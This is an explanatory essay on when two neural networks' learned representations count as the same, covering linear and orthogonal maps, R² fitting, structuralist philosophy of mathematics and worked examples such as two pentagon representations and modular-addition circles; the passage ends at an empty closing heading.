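# When two neural networks have learned the same representation: isomorphism, linear maps and where they fail

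## What a learned representation is and how two are compared

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that control these computations, until the outputs are good. In the process, the middle layers develop a way of encoding the inputs that no programmer specified, called the network's learned representation.

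Two networks that separately learn to recognise dogs will almost never have identical activations, so anyone who wants to call their representations the same has to say which differences don't count. Mathematicians usually do this by treating two structures as the same when an isomorphism, a reversible map that preserves the chosen relations, carries one onto the other. For neural networks, the usual candidate is a linear map, which makes each activation in the second network a fixed weighted sum of the activations in the first.

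### From a layer to a table of numbers

A representation is a function that maps every possible input to a point in p-dimensional space, where p is the number of neurons in the chosen layer and the point's coordinates are their activations on that input. Researchers can't list every possible input, so they choose n inputs, run the network on each, and record the activations in an activation matrix, X. Row i holds the whole layer's activations on input i, and column j holds the activations of neuron j on all n inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) set up the comparison this way in their survey of the field, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Running a second network on the same n inputs gives a matrix Y, which may have a different number of columns. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same input, but column j of X doesn't correspond to column j of Y in this way.

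With inputs as rows, a linear map with matrix A multiplies X from the right, giving XA. Many papers put the inputs in columns and multiply from the left; their formulas are transposed below to match the row form. Most comparisons first centre the data by subtracting each column's mean, so that a constant offset between two networks doesn't count as a difference.

Researchers disagree about which n inputs to use. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes an experiment that compared vision models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found that their representations became more similar as the models grew more powerful. Alexei Efros of Berkeley pointed out that the pictures and captions in that dataset contain very similar information by design. An activation matrix samples the function only at the chosen inputs,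 so two representations can agree on those inputs and differ on others.

### Why neuron 7 need not match neuron 7

The obvious comparison sets column 7 of X beside column 7 of Y. It fails for a reason that is easiest to see in a network with a single hidden layer, which Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write as a sum over its neurons:

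f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₚσ(wₚ·x + bₚ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are neuron j's input weights and offset, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and aⱼ holds the weights from the neuron to the output. Because a sum has the same value in any order, swapping neurons 7 and 12, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged but swaps two columns of the activation matrix. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, all of which compute the same function. Since training starts from random weights, a neuron that responds to dogs is no more likely to end up in position 7 than in any other.

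The same goes for larger components. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that draw information from earlier words, in nine training runs at each of four model sizes. Heads that attend to the word just before consistently emerged around the thousandth training step, but their positions in the network varied much more.

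Like reordering neurons, rescaling them can leave a network's function unchanged. Many networks use a σ that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and offset and halving its outgoing weights doubles one column of X but doesn't change what the network computes. Theiss and colleagues catalogue changes of this sort. They found that when a network has more neurons than its function needs, two versions that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated tables of similarities between inputs.

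### Four kinds of map

A made-up layer with two neurons shows what different maps preserve. Neuron 1 has activation 2 for a car and 0 for a cat, and neuron 2 has activation 1 at night and 0 by day. Photographs of a car and a cat, each taken by day and at night, sit at the four corners of a rectangle. The table gives their positions before and after each of four maps.

| Photograph | Original | Reordered | Rotated | Sheared | Swirled |
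|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat by day | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Car by day | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Cat by night | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (3, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Car by night | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0.4, 2.2) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Reordering changes only which neuron comes first. There is still a neuron for cars and a neuron for night.

Rotations and reflections are called orthogonal maps. They keep every distance and angle, so after this rotation the two daytime photographs are still 2 apart and the rectangle is still a rectangle. But each neuron no longer responds to just one feature. Neuron 1 now goes up for a car and down for night. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained language models share features in this sense, with the directions that represent features in two training runs matching only after a suitable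 rotation.

The shear is an invertible linear map whose matrix has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1). It changes the distances between photographs. The car by day and the cat by night were about 2.24 apart, as far as any two photographs in the original, and are now the closest pair, about 1.41 apart. The shear preserves sums, so the position of the car by night is still the position of the car by day plus that of the cat by night. It also preserves linear readouts, which means that any signal that was a weighted sum of the activations still is, though the weights may change. The car signal was neuron 1 alone and is now neuron 1 minus three times neuron 2, which still gives 2 for both cars and 0 for both cats.

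The last column comes from a map that is invertible and smooth but not linear. It rotates points near (1, 1) by 180 degrees around that point, and the rotation fades to zero a little further out, so the two night photographs swap places and the two day photographs don't move. The cars are now at two opposite corners and the cats at the other two, so no straight line separates cars from cats. An arbitrary invertible map guarantees only that different points stay different, so some decoder, perhaps a complicated one, could still tell the four photographs apart.

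These kinds of map are nested. Every reordering is an orthogonal map, every orthogonal map is an invertible linear map, and every invertible linear map is one of the wider class of invertible maps. If a wider kind of map is allowed, more pairs of representations count as the same, but they are guaranteed to have less in common. Klabunde and colleagues call a comparison invariant to a kind of map if applying such maps to the representations never changes the result, and they argue that the choice of which maps to allow should depend on the case. Allowing rotations makes no sense, for instance, for word representations built so that one axis runs from "dark" to "bright".

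### Fitting a map and testing it

Real networks rarely match exactly under a simple map, so researchers look for the best one. Least-squares fitting chooses the matrix A that brings XA as close as possible to Y, in the sense that the squared entries of Y − XA have the smallest possible sum. Whatever remains in Y − XA at that point is the misfit. With the columns centred, its size relative to the variation in Y gives the variance explained:

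R² = 1 − (sum of squares of Y − XA) / (sum of squares of Y)

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) uses this quantity as one index of similarity. A value of 1 means the map fits perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting each neuron's mean.

Suppose X contains the activations of the car and night neurons on the original four photographs, and Y contains those of a single neuron in another network that fires only for cars by day. Y's activations are 0, 4, 0, 0. Centred, they become −1, 3, −1, −1, and their squares sum to 12. The best weights for predicting Y from X are 1 on the car neuron and −2 on the night neuron, which predict 0, 2, −2, 0. The misfit is −1, 1, 1, −1, with squares summing to 4, so R² is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. The fit is imperfect because "car and daytime together" is not a weighted sum of a car signal and a night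 signal. R² also depends on the direction of the fit, and is only 0.33 when the two neurons of X are predicted from the single neuron of Y.

Neurons whose activations vary more affect R² more. If the second network has another neuron, a plain car detector with activations 0, 20, 0, 20, the map reproduces it perfectly. This neuron adds 400 to the sum of squares of Y and nothing to the misfit, so R² for the pair rises to 0.99, although the map predicts the first neuron as badly as before.

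A high R² can also be meaningless if it is computed on the same inputs used to fit the map. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and no row of X is a weighted sum of the other rows, some A will reproduce any Y exactly, even if Y is random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues proved that, with so few inputs, a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same result for every representation whose rows meet this condition. This matters in practice because some networks have layers with more neurons than the training set has examples. The problem remains even with somewhat more inputs than neurons. For example, an ordinary least-squares map from 4,000 neurons, fitted on 5,000 inputs, will on average explain about 80% of the variance of pure noise on those inputs.

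The remedy is to fit A on one set of inputs and compute R² on others, called held-out inputs. Held-out R² can be negative, which means the map's predictions are worse than predicting the mean. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) describes maps among 11 language models, with prompts from nine domains. One control shuffles the target activations across prompts before fitting, so any fit it achieves can't come from how the two models encode the same prompt. In a harder test, maps fitted on eight domains and tested on the ninth had an average R² of about −0.6. A map fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an R² of −3.82 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A held-out R² therefore needs to be reported with the kind of inputs it was computed on, because new inputs of the same kind are a much easier test than inputs of a new kind.

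### Why the answer matters

Much of the interest comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers do this slow work one model at a time, hoping that the findings carry over to other models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the deliberately speculative claim that features correspond to directions in a layer's activation space and that analogous features form across models. Their best example was curve-detecting neurons, which they had found in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully.

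In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways models might converge. Models might learn the same algorithms but encode them differently, or their representations might themselves converge. The researchers find the second claim less well supported, but convergent representations would make it easier to transfer detailed explanations and tools between models. Without them, even a complete understanding of one model may not extend to the next.

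Some tools built for one model also work in another if a map translates between the two models' activations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports transferring steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The transferred vectors switched the language of the larger model's responses. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between three models from different families, whose activations have different axes and can have different numbers of them. They fitted the maps on neutral text and used them to transfer probes, which are linear readouts trained to detect a concept such as truthfulness. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering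 directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by thresholds fixed in advance.

A linear map can change a probe and a steering vector differently, as the sheared photographs show. In the original layer, (1, 0) is both the probe direction that detects a car and the steering vector that turns a cat into a car. After the shear, the probe direction is (1, −3), but the steering vector still points along (1, 0). A rotation would have kept the two aligned with each other. Whether the sheared layer has "the same" car feature as the original therefore depends on whether one means the probe or the steering vector.

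Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make the general point that representations which look distinct under a rigid kind of map may be identical under a more flexible one. Researchers have defended at least five views of what has to match:

- The linear content: two representations are the same if an invertible linear map relates them. Canonical correlation analysis, a comparison that no such map can change, fits this view.
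- The distances between inputs, up to a uniform change of scale. Centered kernel alignment, which compares two tables of similarities between inputs, belongs here.
- The individual neurons, up to their order.
- The information, as long as some invertible map, however nonlinear, translates each representation into the other.
- The neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs lie closest to which.

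## Does isomorphism make two representations the same?

All five views draw on an idea common in mathematics, that the relations among objects matter rather than the objects themselves. Philosophers call this structuralism. It appeals to people comparing neural networks because the numbering of neurons seems like a detail that a structuralist would ignore. But if applied carelessly, it implies that almost any two representations are the same.

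### Structuralism about numbers

Mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* describes two. John von Neumann's method makes each number the set of all smaller numbers, while Ernst Zermelo's makes each number after 0 the set whose only member is the number before it. So 0 is a member of 2 under von Neumann's method but not under Zermelo's, even though the same theorems of arithmetic hold under both.

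In *What Numbers Could Not Be*, Benacerraf (1965) concluded that it is a mistake to ask which sets the numbers really are. Being 3 is nothing more than coming after 2, 1 and possibly 0, and before 4, 5 and so on. "Any object can play the role of 3," he wrote, as long as other objects fill the other places. He also argued that it only makes sense to ask whether x and y are the same if both belong to some kind with its own conditions for sameness. Colour, history and position settle whether x and y are the same lamppost, but not whether they are the same number, which depends on properties like being prime or being greater than 17.

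Awodey (2014), in *Structuralism, Invariance, and Univalence*, states the structuralist principle that "Isomorphic objects are identical." One textbook builds the real numbers from sequences of fractions and another from sets of fractions, but the two systems are isomorphic, so they are the same for the purposes of analysis. In topology, which ignores stretching, the interval from 0 to 1 is the same space as the interval from 0 to 2, but the two differ when length matters.

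Awodey grants that the principle is literally false in ordinary set theory, since a sequence of fractions is not a set of fractions. Angere (2014), in *A note on Isomorphism and Identity*, points out that it leads to contradictions there, because any two one-member sets are isomorphic and the usual axioms require many different one-member sets. A safer version is only that isomorphic objects share all their structural properties, meaning the properties that isomorphisms preserve. This is true by definition, and Awodey thinks mathematicians use the principle this way in practice. The hard part is telling which properties are structural. For example, McAllester (2019), in *Isomorphism Revisited*, notes that having the number 1 as a node is not a graph-theoretic property, because an isomorphic copy of the graph may not have that node.

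The strong version can also be made true. In constructive type theory, an alternative to set theory, isomorphisms preserve every definable property, so nobody can even ask whether 0 is a member of 2. Vladimir Voevodsky's univalence axiom ensures that this remains true when the theory is extended to include statements about whether two types of object are identical. Roughly, the axiom makes identity equivalent to isomorphism, so the structuralist principle follows from it. In *Univalence and Ontic Structuralism*, Chen (2024) argues that this gives structuralists a better foundation than rival frameworks.

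Even here, though, it matters which isomorphism is used. The logician Martin Davis gave the example of the logarithm, an isomorphism between the positive numbers under multiplication and all the real numbers under addition. It would be odd to call these the same and forget the logarithm, since people used it to do their calculations. Awodey (2014), in *Identity of isomorphic structures*, replied that the specific isomorphism is "quite important". Whatever is true of one group is true of the other only after the isomorphism has translated it, as 2 × 3 = 6 becomes log 2 + log 3 = log 6. So the most radical defence of the principle on offer justifies carrying facts across a particular isomorphism, but not calling two things the same just because some isomorphism exists.

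### Two lines in a two-neuron network

Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, applied the principle to neural networks. He questioned a comparison that Liwei Wang and colleagues had proposed the year before. They treated each column of an activation matrix as a vector with one entry per input, and defined the representation of a group of neurons as the span of their columns, which is the set of all weighted sums of those columns. Two groups are an exact match if they have the same span. Wang's team compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and found high similarity at the input and output layers but low similarity in between. Johnson suspected that the comparison was at fault.

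Johnson's example has two networks, each with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The weights he printed don't produce the activations he listed, but flipping the sign of one weight fixes this. With that change, the first network passes its inputs straight to the hidden neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. The second network reverses the sign of both inputs first. Each output is the activation of hidden neuron 1 minus that of hidden neuron 2.

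Both hidden neurons of the first network have activation 1 on the input (1, 1) and 0 on the input (−1, −1), so both columns are (1, 0). In the second network the activations are swapped, so both columns are (0, 1). Both networks output zero on both inputs, but their hidden layers span different lines, one through (1, 0) and the other through (0, 1).

The two lines are isomorphic as vector spaces, since adding and scaling work the same way along each. Johnson concluded that "we should be considering these representations as identical", and that a comparison that finds no match between them must be missing something.

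The problem is that any two vector spaces with the same number of dimensions are isomorphic, so whether two representations count as the same by Johnson's standard depends only on that number. Pairing a set of axes in one space with a set in the other, in any order, and extending the pairing to weighted sums gives an invertible linear map. If a layer that recognises dogs and a layer that transcribes speech both have activations filling 500 dimensions, they have the same representation by this standard. Given enough rows, 500 columns of random numbers would almost certainly have it too.

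### Newman's objection

Philosophers met this problem in the 1920s. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can know the structure of the physical world but not what it is like in itself. He thought that similar causes produce similar perceptions, so the relations among perceptions mirror the relations among their causes. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman replied in 1928 that people who know only the world's structure know almost nothing about it.

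*Is Structure Not Enough?* (Votsis, 2003) sets out the proof. Take a group of people, some of whom are acquainted with each other, and an equal number of pebbles. Pair each person with a different pebble, in any way. Define a relation R that holds between two pebbles exactly when the people paired with them are acquainted. The pebbles, related by R, then have the same structure as the people, related by acquaintance. This always works, because in logic a relation can be any list of pairs. So learning that the pebbles have this structure under some relation or other tells you only how many pebbles there are.

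Newman argued that Russell's claim would be trivial unless he specified which relation he meant. But if he specified it, he would be claiming to know more than structure. Russell wrote to Newman, admitting that he had been wrong to say that only structure can be known.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985. They argued that scientific knowledge can't be purely structural because it isn't trivial. *The Allegory of Isomorphism* (Isaac 2019) discusses a related argument by Hilary Putnam, who held in 1988 that every physical system carries out every simple computation. He divided the system's behaviour into a series of stages and named them after the steps of the computation.

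Votsis replies to Newman by comparing the structure of the world to the size of a heap. Arithmetic alone gives 133 + 123 = 256, but someone who counts two heaps and finds 133 and 123 objects still learns something about them. Similarly, set theory supplies every possible structure, but we need observation to find out which of them the observed relations have. Votsis agrees with Newman that it is uninformative to claim only that some relation has a given structure. Lutz, in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, likewise separates that claim, which amounts to a claim about how many objects there are, from knowledge of how the actual relations are structured, which is far from trivial.

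Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, wants a stricter definition. A relation would belong to the world only if the world contains a matching property that survives every change that preserves the relation and disappears under changes that don't. No such property corresponds to an arbitrary list of pairs. Kleiner worries, though, about how much of a structure its symmetries determine.

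Isaac requires that the structure on both sides be settled before anyone compares them, and that there be some reason to expect the map to hold, such as a mechanism that produces it. You can invent an ordering of the fractions that matches the ordering of the whole numbers, but that doesn't show that the usual orderings match, since there is always another fraction between any two. His example of a mechanism is the wiring from the eye to the visual cortex. When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in a cat's visual cortex, they had to discover, rather than choose, what the cells responded to. They tried spots of light and other images without success, until a slide pushed too far into the projector sent a moving line across the cat's field of view and a cell fired.

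Isaac's reply is the most useful one for neural networks, but both demands are needed to answer Newman's objection. Johnson's lines meet only the first. Addition and scaling exist on each line before anyone compares them, and the lines are still isomorphic, but Johnson gives no reason to pair a point on one line with any particular point on the other. With networks, the obvious reason to pair two points is that the same photograph produced both.

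### Letting the inputs name the points

Structuralists have considered a similar fix for a different problem. The square roots of −1, i and −i, have all the same structural properties, because swapping them throughout the complex numbers leaves every true equation true. If structure is all there is, structuralists have to explain why i and −i are two numbers and not one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one proposal, which is to add a name for i to the language. A map that swaps i with −i then fails to preserve the structure, because it sends the named number to a different one.

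Inputs can serve as names for the points of a representation. McAllester describes a group as a pair, made up of a set and an operation on that set. In the same spirit, one can describe a representation as a vector space V together with a function f that gives each input x a vector f(x). An isomorphism from this pair to another pair, W and g, is then an invertible linear map A that satisfies

f(x)A = g(x) for every input x.

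A must map the first network's vector for each photograph to the second network's vector for the same photograph, not just map the first space onto the second. We can call this a labelled isomorphism, which is what linear equivalence means. On a sample of inputs, it amounts to XA = Y, where X and Y are the two networks' activation matrices.

Suppose that X and Y have full column rank, meaning that no neuron's column is a weighted sum of the other columns in its layer. Then X and Y are linearly equivalent exactly when their columns span the same space.

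If XA = Y and A is invertible, then the columns of X and Y have the same span. Each column of Y is a weighted sum of the columns of X, with the weights in the corresponding column of A, so the span of Y lies in the span of X. Because X = YA⁻¹, the same reasoning shows that the span of X lies in the span of Y.

For the other direction, suppose that the spans are equal. Each column of Y is then a weighted sum of columns of X, so XA = Y for some matrix of weights A. In the same way, YB = X for some matrix B. Substituting gives XAB = X, or X(AB − I) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Since no column of X is a weighted sum of the others, X times a column of weights is zero only if every weight is zero. So AB = I. Both X and Y have full column rank, so the number of neurons in each layer equals the dimension of the shared span. A is therefore square, and B is its inverse.

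A linear probe with weights w outputs the weighted sum Xw, one value for each input, so the span of X is the set of all signals such a probe can read from that layer. If X and Y have equal spans, linear probes can read the same signals from both layers. If the weights v read a signal from Y, the weights Av read the same signal from X, because Yv = XAv.

This turns Johnson's argument around. The equal-span test is the exact match of Wang and colleagues, the very comparison that Johnson accused of missing an isomorphism. It misses isomorphisms that ignore which input is which, and it should. Any weighted sum of the first network's hidden activations is zero on the input (−1, −1), while a weighted sum of the second network's can take any value there. (Each of his layers has two identical columns, so neither has full column rank. But as long as the layers have equal numbers of neurons, different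 spans still rule out a labelled isomorphism.)

Two inputs are too few to show this if the readout can also add a constant. Any two centred columns with two entries lie on the same line, and Johnson's become (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Adding a third input, (0, 0), for which every hidden neuron outputs 0, makes the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). After centring, these no longer lie on the same line, and the best linear map between them has an R² of 0.25. Like a fitted map, the test needs clearly more inputs than neurons.

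### Two pentagons

It might seem that labels only matter in contrived cases, and that two networks whose points form the same shape will normally turn out to have the same representation. Here is a small example where the shapes are not just isomorphic but identical, and the representations have no linear content in common. There are five inputs, the numbers 0 to 4. The first representation places them around a circle in steps of 72 degrees:

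f(x) = (cos 72x°, sin 72x°)

The second goes round twice as fast, so that g(x) = f(2x).

| Input | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| 2 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| 3 | (−0.81, −0.59) | (0.31, 0.95) |
| 4 | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.81, −0.59) |

Both columns of the table contain the same five points, the corners of a regular pentagon, but in a different order. A line drawn through the inputs in order traces the pentagon's outline under f and a five-pointed star under g. Someone who saw only the points would miss this difference and say that the representations were the same, with no map needed.

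We can find the best linear map that respects the labels by comparing each neuron of f with each neuron of g. All four neurons have an average activation of zero, so centring changes nothing. Multiplying the first neuron of f by the first neuron of g, input by input, gives 1 for input 0 and exactly −0.25 for each of the other four inputs (the factors round to 0.31 and −0.81). The total is 1 − 4 × 0.25 = 0, so the two neurons are uncorrelated. The other three pairings of a neuron of f with a neuron of g also give zero. The two neurons of f are uncorrelated with each other too, so least squares sets every weight to zero. The best linear map therefore sends every point to the origin, and R² is 0.

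No least-squares fit can do worse than that on the inputs used to fit it. Centred columns with five entries lie in a four-dimensional space. The neurons of f span two of those dimensions and the neurons of g span the two orthogonal to them, so every linear readout of f is uncorrelated with every linear readout of g. A nonlinear map can still turn f into g on all five inputs by sending the point (c, s) to (c² − s², 2cs), which doubles the angle.

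### Networks that add on a clock

Trained networks do use circles like these. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so with the five numbers 0 to 4, 3 + 4 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) summarises their finding that the networks place the inputs on a circle as rotations and combine them with trigonometric identities.

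This works because adding two numbers on either pentagon means adding their angles, and angles start again from zero at 360 degrees, just as the numbers do on the clock. The angles under g are twice those under f. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) describes a family of these circles. When p, the count of numbers on the clock, is an odd prime, their frequencies run from 1 to (p − 1)/2, and neighbouring numbers on the circle can differ by steps other than 1. With five numbers there are two frequencies, one for f and one for g. Nothing in the task favours either one, because doubling every number on the clock keeps every correct sum correct.

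If one network used only frequency 1 and another used only frequency 2, both would add numbers by rotating around a circle, but a linear map fitted between their circles would explain none of the variance. Whether to call their representations the same depends on whether "the same" refers to the method or to what a probe for a particular number would find.

How often trained networks differ like this depends on how many frequencies each one uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a two-layer network with 512 neurons, trained on a clock of 23 numbers. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports that frequencies spread evenly across the neurons of such networks. Two such networks wouldn't have the pentagon problem, but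 their agreement would mean little. Suppose each network's input weights form a table with one row per number. Eleven frequencies with two dimensions each make 22 dimensions, which is the most that centred columns of 23 numbers can span, so the two tables have to span the same space. Comparing two networks is informative when each uses only some of the frequencies, because the second might not use the same ones as the first.

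### Matching without labels

The pentagons are an extreme case, and real data is much less regular. In practice, the relations among the points may usually be enough to show which point corresponds to which. If so, a structuralist could leave the inputs unlabeled after all.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks with the same design and took 1,024 samples from each dataset. They scaled every activation vector to length 1, then searched for the rotation or reflection that brought the first network's vectors as close as possible to the second's. Their closeness score averaged over all pairs of vectors, one from each network, without using information about which pairs came from the same image. The search often got stuck in bad fits, so they ran it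 from 50 random starting positions and kept the highest-scoring result.

They then used that map to connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other and measured how well the combined network classified images. For comparison, they fitted a rotation or reflection with all 1,024 pairs labelled and tried an earlier unlabelled method called Latent Functional Maps.

| Dataset | Fitted with labels | Narayanaswamy and colleagues, no labels | Latent Functional Maps, no labels |
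|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.79% | 96.55% | 27.73% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 73.48% | 72.80% | 19.62% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 34.51% | 31.20% | 1.42% |

On these datasets the labels added very little. This is good evidence that the relations among points can determine how two representations correspond, although classification accuracy doesn't test whether individual points are matched correctly. A map that sent one representation's cat region to the other's would score well even if it mixed up the individual cats. The method had less success with richer representations. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report that it often still needed some labelled pairs for the image-and-caption model CLIP and for FastText word vectors.

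They suggest that success depends on how little symmetry the points have, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. If two different isomorphisms, h and k, both carry structure A onto structure B, then applying h and undoing k carries A onto itself while moving at least one point. Such a map is a symmetry of A, so the relations fix a unique correspondence exactly when A has no symmetries. Benacerraf's numbers have none, because the series has a first member and every other number has its own distance from it, so the relations alone can single out 3. A circle is at the other extreme, and McAllester points out that it has no special point, since a rotation can carry any point to any other.

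The four photographs of a car and a cat, by day and by night, are an intermediate case. They sat at the corners of a rectangle, which has four symmetries, including the one that moves nothing. An unlabelled method given two copies of the rectangle would therefore find four perfect fits. One is correct, one swaps cars with cats, one swaps day with night, and one does both. More computing would not help the method tell them apart. Adding photographs of trucks might, if they lay close to the cars and far from the cats, because swapping cars with cats would then put the trucks in the wrong place. A large and varied dataset probably has many such asymmetries, which would explain why the method worked on photographs.

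The pentagon pair is worse than the rectangle because no linear map matches the labels. A pentagon has ten symmetries, so an unlabelled method would find ten perfect fits between f and g, all of them wrong. A perfect fit between unlabelled points is therefore evidence of a correspondence only if a correct linear map exists. The labelled fit shows that one did exist in the classifier experiments.

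### The structure has to come first

Naming the inputs makes the comparison meaningful, but it doesn't settle what else has to match. Angere makes the same point about the real numbers, which have no single structure, only the different structures they have as a bare set, an ordered set, a group under addition or a field. Awodey agrees that isomorphism always depends on which maps one chooses to count as preserving structure.

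The two pentagons can be the same or different depending on that choice.

| What has to match | Are f and g the same? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vector space, inputs unnamed | Yes | Both fill a plane |
| Distances, inputs unnamed | Yes | The five points coincide |
| Linear readouts, inputs named | No | The best linear map has an R² of 0 |
| Distances, inputs named | No | Inputs 0 and 1 are 1.18 apart in f and 1.90 apart in g |
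| Individual neurons, inputs named | No | No neuron of f has the same activations as a neuron of g |
| Nearest neighbours, inputs named | No | Input 0 is next to 1 and 4 in f, and next to 2 and 3 in g |
| Information, inputs named | Yes | Doubling the angle translates f into g, and some such map exists between any two representations that keep the inputs apart |

The structuralist principle is compatible with every row of this table, so it gives no reason to choose one over another. It only justifies ignoring whatever the chosen row leaves out. The reason for choosing a row has to come from what the representation is for. In a neural network, the next layer usually starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so linear readouts are a natural place to start.

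## The view that any invertible linear map preserves the representation

An invertible linear map applied to a layer's activations can be cancelled by adjusting the next layer's weights, which leaves all later computations unchanged. On this view, the map therefore only redescribes the representation, as switching from miles to kilometres redescribes a distance.

### How the next layer absorbs the map

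Let X be a layer's activation matrix and W the next layer's weights, with one column for each neuron in the next layer. The next layer then starts by computing XW. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W. The result is the same:

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW

This holds exactly, for every input and every invertible A, so the network's output can't tell anyone which version of the layer they have.

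Rotating the activations for the car and cat photographs gave one neuron a value of −0.8, which a neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero can't produce. A layer of such neurons therefore needs an extra linear step, between the neurons and the next layer's weights, to carry out the map.

### Angles depend on the coordinates

Researchers often measure how similarly a network represents two inputs by the cosine of the angle between their activation vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) argues that these cosines depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, because an invertible linear map can change them even if the next layer's weights are adjusted to undo the map and keep the network's output the same.

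The shear can greatly change the cosine between two photographs. In the original layer, the car by day is at (2, 0) and the cat by night is at (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. After the shear, they are at (2, 0) and (3, 1), and their cosine is 6/(2√10), or about 0.95. By this measure, two unrelated photographs have become nearly identical, although the next layer can compute exactly the same things from either version of the layer.

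Cain tried this on small trained networks, multiplying the hidden activations by an invertible matrix and adjusting the final weights to compensate. In a network that classified handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosines between images changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after. On average, 72% of the images that appeared on either list appeared on both. Two lists of ten with that much overlap share more than eight images, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, rather than the 28% Cain infers.

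In a second network, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs, an invertible linear map that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of about 37% of images. A rotation, which stretches every direction equally, did not change the cosines.

The algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, so these experiments measure only how much a map chosen by Cain distorts the geometry. They don't show that separately trained networks differ by maps like these.

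Cain suggests two remedies. One is to use only comparisons that no invertible linear map can change. The other is to put every representation into standard coordinates before comparing them. Whitening, for example, mixes and rescales the centred neurons until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It turns both the original rectangle of photographs and its sheared version into squares. The two squares may be rotated or reflected relative to each other, but their cosines agree.

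### Interpretability without coordinates

The same reasoning applies to tools for interpreting networks. Suppose a tool looks for single neurons that track whether a photograph shows a car. It succeeds on the original layer but fails on the sheared one, where no single neuron tracks this. A linear probe succeeds on both. If the two layers have the same representation, the first tool's results differ only because of the coordinates.

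Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, turn this into a rule for choosing probes. They require every probe available in one set of coordinates to have a counterpart in every other set. They also limit the family of probes to a finite number of adjustable weights, so that success reflects the representation and not the probe's ability to learn. They prove that the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree-one case.

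However, allowing any invertible change of coordinates erases most of the differences between weight matrices. If W is the weight matrix between two layers, changing coordinates by A in the first layer and by B in the second turns W into A⁻¹WB. For any W, some choice of A and B makes this a matrix with ones along part of the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The number of ones, called the rank of W, is the only property that no choice of A and B can change. It counts the independent weighted sums that the first layer passes to the second. If a layer of 500 neurons passes on only 20 of these, it does so in any coordinates.

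Researchers like to find sparse connections, where most weights are zero, because these are easier to understand. But if any invertible linear map preserves the representation, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary, and every weight matrix is sparse in some coordinates. Sparsity is therefore informative only if there is a reason to prefer certain coordinates, and that reason must come from the data, the initial weights or the nonlinear functions that the neurons compute.

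### Why equal outputs force a linear map

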